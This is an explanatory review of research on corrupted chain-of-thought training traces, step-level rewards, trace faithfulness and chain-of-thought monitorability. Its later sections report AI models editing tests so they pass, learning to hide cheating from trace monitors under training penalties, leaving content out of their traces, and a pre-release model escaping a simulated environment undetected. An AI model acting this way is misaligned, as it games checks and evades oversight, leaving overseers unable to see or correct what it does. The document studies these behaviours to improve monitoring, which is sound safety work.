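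A separate test gave six models a short solution padded with fluent but irrelevant text. The padding changed accuracy by −2.5 to +4.9 points. A solution of similar length with more detailed reasoning raised accuracy by 2 to 25 points.

Wording alone had some effect. Rewriting a trace at greater length, with the same facts and calculations, typically raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points. The benefit grew when the researchers blanked out every number, probably because the longer version still described how the quantities were related.

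These results are evidence against length as the main reason that ordinary traces help, but they don't rule it out for the small maze model. The models in these experiments all had a trace or a short solution to work from, and none had trained on the padding. The experiments with dots showed that a model may need the right training data before it can use empty tokens, so the word-problem model may not have learned to use the extra positions, even if they could have helped.

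### Problems that need no trace

A bad trace can lower a model's accuracy only on problems where the model needs a good one. This explains why Puduppully and colleagues' swapped model did well on a test of mostly short problems, and why the pre-trained maze model solved nearly all Wilson mazes regardless of what its training traces contained.

The share of gain retained corrects for easy problems when the baseline is a model trained on answers alone. Easy problems therefore can't explain why the small maze model retained 105% of the gain, unless its baseline was artificially low. They could partly explain why clean and corrupted traces gave similar results in the mathematics experiments. Those experiments have no such baseline, except for Li and colleagues', which have one only for worked solutions.

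### Answers that contain their own steps

When the answer has several steps, the model can work through the problem while writing it, even if the trace was useless. For example, a maze model can work out its path cell by cell, but a word-problem model has to produce a single number all at once.

A model trained with reinforcement learning can solve nearly every maze without writing a valid trace. When Valmeekam and colleagues trained the small swapped model further with GRPO, its accuracy on Wilson mazes rose from 83.3% to 99.5%. The clean model reached only 89.6%. The swapped model's traces were still all invalid, so the path was the only text it wrote that followed the maze in the question.

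Li and colleagues also left a step-by-step solution after the altered thoughts, so their model could still work through a problem there. This may be why it scored 77.0% on MATH-500 even after training on thoughts in which every step came from other problems. But that was lower than its score before fine-tuning, so the intact solution may have limited the damage, but it didn't make the irrelevant thoughts useful.

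A direct test would be to ask the maze models for a single number, such as the length of the shortest path. If writing out the path is what keeps the swapped model accurate, it should do much worse on this question, while the clean model should still be able to count the steps in its search.

### Long traces that go wrong

A model that relies on its trace can be misled by an error in it or fail to finish. Ignoring the trace avoids both problems, as long as the model eventually stops writing and answers.

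Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) found in *Boule or Baguette?* that even correct training traces can hurt for this reason. They trained models to judge whether statements in formal logic were true. Some models wrote a proof first, and others answered immediately. The training statements had proofs up to the median length, and the test statements had longer proofs.

Writing a proof helped on varied statements with fairly short proofs but hurt on a narrower set based on the pigeonhole principle, the rule that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least one hole must hold two. These pigeonhole statements can require extremely long proofs. A 7-billion-parameter model that answered immediately was up to 50 points more accurate on them than one that wrote a proof. The proof-writing models made fewer wrong judgements overall but often never reached an answer.

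Tong and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a much simpler task, where a one-layer model decides whether one symbol leads to another along a chain. Doubling the network's width let a model that answered directly handle chains about twice as long, but a model that first listed the symbols in the chain could handle chains only about 1.4 times as long. The model that listed the symbols had more trouble picking out the relevant one as its trace grew.

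The clean maze model has the same weakness. Valmeekam and colleagues trained one on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose A* traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. It solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, 35.0% of those that needed 3,500 to 4,000 tokens and 16.2% of those that needed 4,000 to 4,500. They didn't test a swapped model on these mazes, but its accuracy should fall more slowly if it avoids the errors of a long search.

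This explanation also predicts that swapped traces have no advantage where clean traces rarely go wrong. The word problems are such a case, since the clean model made almost no mistakes on problems of up to 15 operations. The pre-trained maze model also wrote valid traces for all its correct DFS paths, and in that case clean traces did much better than swapped ones.

On Drunkard's Walk mazes, the pre-trained model did best after training on paths alone, so writing a trace seems to have hurt, as this explanation predicts. But an irrelevant trace hurt more than a relevant one, which doesn't fit the explanation.

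### Small tests and low baselines

The last explanation is that the similarity is partly due to chance. Li and colleagues' four-test averages each have a standard error of almost 3 points. If the errors were independent, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 4 points, a third of the gain from clean traces. Testing both models on the same problems reduces this error, but the data still can't distinguish a 73% share of that gain from 60% or 90%.

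Two of Puduppully and colleagues' models trained on clean traces differed by 10 points, so repeated runs matter as well as larger tests. Swapped traces had a small lead over clean ones on Wilson mazes, but that result comes from one run of each.

A baseline that is too low also inflates the share of gain retained, and such errors are common in research on Qwen models. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including that of Shao and colleagues, with official or standardised results and found discrepancies. They argue that a trained model should at least outscore the original model prompted with a few worked examples. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, which wraps the question in conversation markers, sharply lowered the base models' scores. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored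 the score Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reach without the template.

Neither problem can explain all the high shares. Yu and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each problem, and for three of the four student models they tested, training on wrong-answer traces came within 1.2 points of training on correct ones. That gap is small enough that the share is high under almost any reasonable baseline. The small maze model's large advantage on Searchformer-style mazes also held up in a repeat run.

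### Why swapped traces help in mazes but not in word problems

The small maze model and the word-problem model have the most sharply conflicting results in the table. Both started from random weights and trained on swapped traces, but the maze model kept all of the gain and the word-problem model kept none. The pre-trained maze model is a useful third case because it also kept none of the gain, even though it has the same task as the small maze model.

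| | Small maze model | Pre-trained maze model | Word-problem model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 380 million | 8 billion | 124 million |
| Different training problems | 500,000 | 50,000 | About 51 million |
| Examples seen, counting repeats | 2 million | 200,000 | About 51 million |
| Form of the answer | A list of cells | A list of cells | One number |
| Accuracy from answers alone (%) | 0.0 (DFS) | 78.2 (DFS) | 24.7 (15 operations) |
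| Gain retained with swapped traces (%) | 97 | −8 | −6 |

Puduppully and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and the maze results to the task, since harder word problems need more calculations in sequence. This probably explains part of the difference. A trace taken from a different word problem can't supply the intermediate results the model needs, and the model has nowhere else to write them. A maze model can still write out the steps in its answer, because the answer is the path.

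But the task can't fully explain the high accuracy, because the pre-trained model solved the same kinds of maze and gained nothing from swapped traces. The two models had different baselines, since the pre-trained model had learned to solve most DFS mazes from paths alone and the small one had learned to solve none.

The small model's baseline probably reflects poor training more than a real need for traces, as Nolte and colleagues' trace-free maze model suggests. The small swapped model could also find paths without relevant reasoning, especially after GRPO. The word-problem baseline had a much better chance to learn, with about 25 times as many examples and no repeats.

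Swapped traces most likely helped the small maze model mainly during training. They may have taught it the grid's structure, or given it enough extra training text to escape a poor solution. Once it had learned to find a path, it could write the path out step by step whatever the trace contained. In the other two cases, training on answers had already taught the model most of what it could do without a relevant trace.

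This account combines several inferences, and it doesn't explain why the swapped model matched the clean one instead of just beating the baseline. A plausible reason is that the clean model made errors in long searches. On word problems, clean traces were short enough for the model to write almost perfectly, so the swapped model needed close to 100% accuracy to match it.

### Experiments that could decide between the explanations

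The most useful missing control is replacing each trace with a row of dots of the same length. In the small maze model, the dots would provide as many token positions as a swapped trace but no information about how cells connect. If dots worked equally well, the extra positions would be enough to explain the high accuracy. If not, something in the swapped text must matter, even though it describes the wrong maze.

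The model trained only on paths also got much less training per maze. Valmeekam and colleagues trained each small model for the same number of steps, but a trace can add thousands of tokens to an example, and the model learns from all of them. Researchers should give the paths-only model a comparable amount of computation and choose its learning rate separately before treating 10.0% as the highest accuracy that training on paths alone can reach.

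Other comparisons would separate the remaining explanations:

| Experiment | Result to look for |
|---|---|
| Put the swapped trace after the path in training, so that the model can answer without writing it | If accuracy stays high, the trace helped through training and not as text to compute with |
| Fine-tune a pre-trained model on swapped word-problem traces, and compare it with one trained on answers alone | A gain would suggest that the traces draw out existing skills |
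| Train the small maze model on wrong paths that follow clean traces | High accuracy in the trace but not the path would show that it learned the two separately |
| Test models trained on wrong-answer traces on problems written after the models' release | A larger gap between clean and corrupted traces would point to memorised answers |

Each comparison would need several training runs and a baseline trained on answers alone. Reporting results by difficulty would also help, because average accuracy over mostly easy problems can be high even when a model fails all the hard ones.

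## What follows for rewarding reasoning steps and for reading them

Researchers can train a model to answer well after writing a trace unrelated to the problem, but this doesn't show that models trained on meaningful traces ignore theirs. Training favours ignoring swapped traces because their content, unlike that of clean traces, never helps predict the answer. When Hao and colleagues inserted a sentence into the traces of three ordinary reasoning models, the answers usually changed.

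The evidence does support some weaker conclusions. High accuracy is not evidence that a model's traces are valid, since the small maze model solved most mazes without writing one valid trace. A concise, orderly trace is weak evidence of planning, since a model can learn to write that way from its training data. Rewarding only correct answers does not ensure that the steps before them are valid.

Puduppully and colleagues also don't claim that traces don't matter, because a model that writes an invalid trace may still have reasoned usefully inside the network. But their clean model wrote more invalid traces on harder problems, although nothing in its training rewarded concealment. Traces that are reliable on familiar tasks may therefore mislead readers on unfamiliar ones.

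### How step rewards work

Process supervision usually relies on a reward model, a second network that reads a problem and a solution and estimates the probability that each step is correct. It learns from steps that people, or sometimes programs, have marked right or wrong. One way to score a whole solution is to multiply the probabilities. For the pens problem, the steps "4 × 12 = 48" and "48 − 9 = 39" might get 0.98 and 0.97, for a score of 0.95. The steps in the invalid trace "4 × 12 = 46. 46 − 9 = 39." might get 0.05 and 0.10, for a score of 0.005. Outcome reward would be the same for both solutions, since both end in 39.

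Developers can use scores for individual reasoning steps to pick the best of many finished solutions, or as a reward in reinforcement learning. When used as a reward, the scores also show where a solution went wrong, whereas outcome reward penalises every step of a failed attempt, including the good ones.

The best-known case for the method is Lightman and colleagues' *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), from OpenAI. People labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions written by a version of GPT-4, and a reward model trained on those labels chose among up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems, the set now known as MATH-500. It chose a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. Lightman and colleagues also saw a safety benefit in rewarding reasoning that people have approved.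 But they used the reward model only to select solutions, and did not test whether rewarding steps teaches a model to write valid ones.

Uesato and colleagues measured the accuracy of answers and the validity of the reasoning separately in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022). On GSM8K, feedback on steps and feedback on answers led to similar accuracy, but getting correct reasoning required either step feedback or a reward model that imitated it. In their best system, 3.4% of correct answers had faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0% in the best earlier system. Reward models trained only on final answers also learned to recognise faulty steps to some extent, so the two methods are less distinct than they sound.

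Process supervision has since become less common. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write that process reward models have "taken a back seat" since the success of DeepSeek-R1. Puduppully and colleagues note that neither DeepSeek-R1-Zero nor Kimi K1.5, another reasoning model with a published recipe, used process reward models. Besides the risk of exploitation, DeepSeek cited the difficulty of defining a step in general reasoning and of judging automatically whether a step is right. The leading American companies publish much less about their methods, so the published recipes may not be typical.

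### Whether valid steps need their own reward

The corruption experiments suggest a reason to bring back step rewards. If a model can be accurate without valid steps, rewarding accuracy won't reliably produce valid steps, so a developer who wants them has to train for them. The maze experiments support this. GRPO raised one model's accuracy, but the share of its correct paths with valid traces fell by almost half.

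But the same training left another maze model's traces almost entirely valid. Outcome reward scores only the final answer, so whether the traces stay valid depends on whether valid steps are the easiest way to a correct one. If a model can't solve a long derivation any other way, outcome reward indirectly favours valid steps. The argument for step rewards is strongest where the model can reach the correct answer without valid steps.

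That is also where step rewards are least able to make traces faithful. Suppose a model earns one point for a correct answer and one for valid steps. It could calculate 4 × 12 = 48, write that down and subtract 9 from the written number to get 39. It could also work out 39 directly from the question and write "4 × 12 = 48" only because that line earns a point. Both methods earn two points, so the reward can't favour the first, and process supervision can produce valid traces that the model doesn't use to reach its answer.

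To reward faithfulness, a developer would have to test for it during training, for example by changing a written step and checking that the answer changes too. The developer could also restrict the network so that information must pass through the trace, as *CASE* describes. Either approach could lower accuracy, because mistakes in the trace would then affect the answer.

Lightman and Uesato studied short solutions, and there is little evidence on how step rewards affect the long traces of current models. The maze task would allow a clean test because Valmeekam and colleagues already have a program that checks every record in a search trace. They could train two copies of one model, rewarding one for the path alone and the other for valid records as well. Replacing records at test time would then show whether the second model used its valid trace to find the path.

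### The case against reading traces as thoughts

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that researchers should stop treating traces as a record of thinking. They accept that traces improve accuracy and that some passages make sense to a reader. But they think those passages may make sense because the model imitates human text, so users can't rely on them when deciding whether to trust an answer. For example, they don't take "aha" in a DeepSeek-R1 trace as a sign of sudden insight, because the model's next pass differs only in having one more token in its input.

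As in the maze paper, they suggest thinking of a trace as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, some extra text A makes a correct solution more likely:

P(correct | T + A) > P(correct | T)

This inequality can hold even if A means nothing to a person. Meaningless strings can make a model break its safety rules, so text can have strong effects on a model without making sense to people. On this view, reasoning training teaches a model to write its own helpful additions.

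Kambhampati and colleagues emphasise that traces can lead people to trust answers they shouldn't. In a study they cite by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, people who couldn't check an answer themselves were more likely to accept a wrong one when they also saw the model's trace, or a summary of it, than when they saw the answer alone. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore recommend checking the answer itself, and consider it unwise to depend on traces for safety monitoring until there is better evidence that they correspond to what the model computes.

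The corruption experiments support the claim that a trace *need not* have meaning, which is how Kambhampati and colleagues put their position in their more careful statements. The experiments don't show that ordinary models' traces usually lack meaning. The pre-trained maze model, for instance, did much better on one type of maze with relevant traces than with swapped ones.

Checking the answer also can't fully replace monitoring the trace. Suppose a coding model is asked to fix a program but instead edits the tests so that they always pass. An automatic checker that runs those tests will accept the result. The trace may be the only place the model mentions the change, although a careful reviewer could also find it in the code. Kambhampati and colleagues make an exception for instructions that a model sends to outside tools, since the tools must be able to interpret them. These instructions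 show what the model did, but they often don't show why it did it.

### Traces as stored state

Levy and colleagues take a middle position. They hold that a trace really does drive the computation, but as stored state and not as an explanation. Their example is a program that calculates the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number depends on all the earlier ones. To reach the sixth, the program writes

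1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42

and reads the whole list each time it adds a number. The earlier numbers are necessary for calculating 42, but nobody would call them an explanation of how the program calculated it. The formula appears nowhere in the list.

A program's list of results could mislead a reader in two ways. The program could calculate two numbers at a time and write down only the second, leaving out half of the results. Or it could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads. The list would then be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which looks wrong but works just as well. Levy and colleagues warn that a sentence such as "I need to reconsider this approach" might similarly give the model information that has little to do with the sentence's ordinary meaning.

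Treating the trace as state explains how an invalid trace can still influence an answer. If that is right, changing the trace should change what happens next. A model that adds 10 to every number in its trace would pass this test, because altering 24 would spoil the final result, though it would fail a reader's check. A model trained on swapped traces should fail both, since its answer shouldn't depend on what the trace contains. The explanation therefore applies only to models that use the traces they write.

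### What a monitor needs from a trace

A safety monitor is a person or program, often another language model, that watches a model for unwanted behaviour. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well observers can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A monitor doesn't need a trace to be valid or faithful in every detail. For example, a trace with a wrong multiplication can still reveal that a model plans to edit the tests. Validity is also not enough, because a flawless derivation can leave out the hint that the model relied on.

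In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues made the general case for monitoring models by reading their reasoning. They argued that a transformer has to write out some of its reasoning on sufficiently hard tasks, because written tokens are its only way to carry results from its later layers back to its earlier ones. Models may also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't have to. But Korbak and colleagues called this opportunity "fragile", since new training methods or new kinds of network could remove it. Kambhampati and colleagues take that warning as a sign that even supporters doubt the connection between trace and answer, but it could equally be a reason to measure and protect that connection.

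Emmons, Jenner and colleagues tested the argument about hard tasks in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (July 2025). They distinguished between traces in which a model rationalises an answer and traces it uses to compute one. In earlier experiments, models had followed a hint without mentioning it, but the hint had given them the answer. When Emmons and colleagues made the hidden task hard enough that the model had to work through it in writing, its traces showed what it was doing. Models could learn to hide their intentions, but only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated optimisation against the monitor.

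Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI designed three kinds of test to measure monitorability in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah also describe these tests in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), as does *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026).

| Test | What the monitor must work out from the trace | Example |
|---|---|---|
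| Intervention | Whether something added to the prompt influenced the response | A hint pointing to one option |
| Process | Which steps the model used to solve the problem | The theorems needed for a physics question |
| Outcome property | Whether the response has some property | Cheating on a coding task that has no honest solution |

A common score for a monitor is the geometric mean of the share of real cases it catches and the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores √(0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.85. A monitor that flags every case scores zero because it clears none of the innocent ones.

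Guan and colleagues found that monitors worked better with access to traces than with actions alone. Most of the leading models they tested were fairly monitorable, and longer traces were generally more informative. Reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not noticeably reduce monitorability. *RFEval*'s lower faithfulness scores after reinforcement learning don't necessarily conflict with this, since a model can depend less on its trace while the trace still reveals what a monitor is meant to detect.

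### How much a model can do without writing

The argument about hard tasks requires a measure of how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest chain of calculations a model can carry out without an intermediate step that people can read.

A network's depth here is the number of simple operations, each on at most two numbers, that must happen in sequence. Operations that can run at the same time count as one step. Adding eight numbers therefore has a depth of three, because the network can add them in pairs, then add the four results in pairs, then add the last two. Multiplying a number by a weight adds one step, and so does a simple activation function. In a tiny network with one input, two layers of four units and one output, the first layer takes 2 steps, the second takes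 4 and the output takes 3, for a total depth of 9.

They then mark the readable points and measure only the chains between them. In an ordinary language model, every written token is a readable point, so the relevant chain lies within a single pass. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text lengths, the depth is at most 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The true depth could be lower, since someone might find a shallower way to do the same calculation.

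The table shows how the bound grows in different designs, for a network with L layers, D numbers in each hidden state and T tokens of text.

| Design | Depth grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from each token to the next | (L + T) × log D |
| Transformer that reasons for C steps in hidden states instead of written tokens | C × L × (log T + log D) |
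| Model with a lasting memory that people can't read | No limit from L, T and D alone |

This makes the earlier results on filler tokens more precise. A row of dots lengthens the text, which affects an ordinary transformer's depth only through log T, while reasoning in hidden states multiplies the depth by the number of steps.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer under a slightly different definition:

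depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

where each logarithm is rounded up. With 60 layers, hidden states of 8,192 numbers and 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. If the same network took 1,000 reasoning steps in hidden states before writing anything, its depth would be about 5.2 million. None of the open models that write out their reasoning exceeds 17,000.

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that produces text by revising many tokens over repeated passes. The model's depth depends heavily on whether people can interpret the information carried from one revision to the next. It is 28.6 times that of a comparable Gemma model if they can't, and 1.1 times if they can.

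Sheffield and colleagues settle such cases by counting tokens as readable if the model learned their meaning from ordinary text and still uses them as text. This excludes the 64 new tokens in Abstract Chain-of-Thought but includes ordinary words after reinforcement learning, even if the traces become garbled. A developer can therefore calculate the depth before training starts, but training on swapped traces doesn't change it. A low depth limits how much sequential work a model can do between tokens, but it doesn't show that the words the model writes describe that work.

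Brown-Cohen and colleagues, citing Levy and colleagues, acknowledge a related limit, which is that a readable token shows the state of a computation at one point but not the method that produced it. They add that language models learn from written human reasoning, which usually spells out its method, so the models' traces often do too. The Catalan program was not trained on written human reasoning.

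### Recent models can do more unwritten

A depth of several thousand operations allows a lot of computation, and newer models use it better. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, an AISI report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude from pre-release tests that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news story about the report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any reasoning, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed problems of about 6 minutes at most.

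More tasks are therefore easy enough for a model to do without revealing anything. This is compatible with the argument of Emmons and colleagues, but a task must now be harder for that argument to apply. Sheffield and colleagues also note that Astra is substantially less monitorable than OpenAI's previous models. They think a deeper network may be part of the reason, although OpenAI's chief scientist has said Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

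AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their traces. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep doing it over tens of thousands of words. How often models leave content out without being told to is unknown. Measuring how well a model can control its trace isn't a simple substitute for measuring monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared the two across 12 models and found that the relation depended on what the model had to control and on the monitorability test.

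Watching only a model's actions is becoming less reliable too. In AISI's most weakly protected simulated environment, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and it refused to try in 64% of the test runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor couldn't read the traces, and the figures don't show how many escapes it would have caught if it could.

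### What happens when training penalises the trace

OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* tested what happens when a developer penalises the bad behaviour that a monitor finds in a model's traces. The monitor was a second language model, which read the first model's traces as it worked on coding tasks. The monitor caught far more cheating when it read the traces than when it saw only actions and outputs, even when it was the weaker model. Adding its verdict to the reward made the first model behave better initially, but with more training that model learned to cheat without mentioning it in its traces.

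Google measured a similar effect in a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally covered the written reasoning. The results are from its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the traces, but signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

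If the signs of cheating track the number of shortcuts, these figures imply that for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took about 126 at the end. The number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. The penalty didn't make cheating rarer, but it probably made it harder to see, because in a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the trace, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate.

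Leaving the trace out of the reward may not stop training from removing information from it. In small-scale experiments, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found that penalising mentions of a kind of cheating in a model's final output also removed them from its trace, even when the information was useful for the task. The same weights produce both texts, so behaviour learned in one can carry over to the other.

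These results complicate the case for process supervision. None of these experiments tested rewarding correct algebra, which differs from penalising an admission of cheating. But rewarding approved steps also favours traces that look good to the grader. A model that takes a shortcut and then writes a convincing derivation would score well on both answer and steps. A developer who wants to use traces for monitoring therefore has a reason to keep step rewards narrow, for example by using a program that checks arithmetic instead of a judge that rates how good the reasoning looks.

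### Choosing training traces

A developer who cares only about accuracy can be fairly tolerant of flawed traces. Traces that end in wrong answers are usable when correct ones are scarce, at least on ordinary mathematics. Models also tend to learn more from long raw traces than from tidy summaries. But traces that state the answer before deriving it are worth avoiding, even when every line is true.

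If people will rely on reading the student's traces, the relevance of training traces to their problems matters more than these accuracy results suggest. Swapped traces can preserve accuracy on some tasks, but they teach the student to write text unrelated to its answers. Wrong-answer traces are less of a concern because they still deal with the right problem, but nobody has tested how they affect a student's dependence on its trace. Sheffield and colleagues warn that a student could learn things from a teacher with high opaque depth that it wouldn't have learned by itself, such as how to hide information in ordinary-looking text. They want developers to disclose when they distil from such models.

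### Paying for readability

Kambhampati and colleagues regard readable traces as a burden. They point out that DeepSeek trained R1 to stop mixing English and Chinese, and say that this lowered accuracy without any measured gain in validity. DeepSeek did report that rewarding the model for keeping to one language slightly lowered its performance. But the finished R1, which also had other training, scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, slightly higher than R1-Zero's 77.9%. The loss was evidently small enough for the other training to make up.

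Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the reader. A customer who wants to understand an answer may be better served by a separate explanation, provided that nobody presents it as a record of how the model found the answer. A monitor needs the original trace, which can be long and ugly as long as it contains the relevant information. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model reasoning at length could match a larger model reasoning briefly and be easier to monitor. This approach takes more computation but doesn't put any pressure on the wording of the trace.

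Some researchers try to train models directly to produce informative traces. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) lists methods that use edited traces, rewards from a monitor, or feedback on whether a trace helps an observer predict the model's behaviour in altered situations. In principle, rewarding disclosure is safer than penalising it, but the reward still depends on a judge that the model could learn to exploit.

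### Testing a trace before relying on it

Nwadike and colleagues argue that benchmarks should score a trace's validity and faithfulness as well as the answer, because accuracy alone does little to help developers find out why a model fails. The choice of test depends on what the trace is used for.

| Question | Test | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model need the trace? | Have it answer immediately, with and without filler | A model that can do without the trace may still use it |
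| Is the trace valid? | Check each step against the problem with a program or an expert | Surface checks miss steps that use the wrong quantity |
| Does the answer depend on the trace? | Change a step that should alter the answer, then let the model continue | The model may notice the change and correct it in writing |
| Can a monitor find bad behaviour? | Plant known cases and count both misses and false alarms | Easy cases may not resemble the dangerous ones |
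| Can the model hide it? | Tell it to evade the monitor while still doing the task | A later model may succeed where this one failed |

A monitor that reads traces should also have to beat one that sees only actions, since otherwise the trace adds nothing. The tests should include problems harder than those in training, because Puduppully and colleagues saw validity decline on such problems. Developers need to repeat the tests after every round of training that could affect the trace. Cheng's post gives an example of what happens without such tests. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its written reasoning than any model current in October 2026, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures such control did not yet exist.
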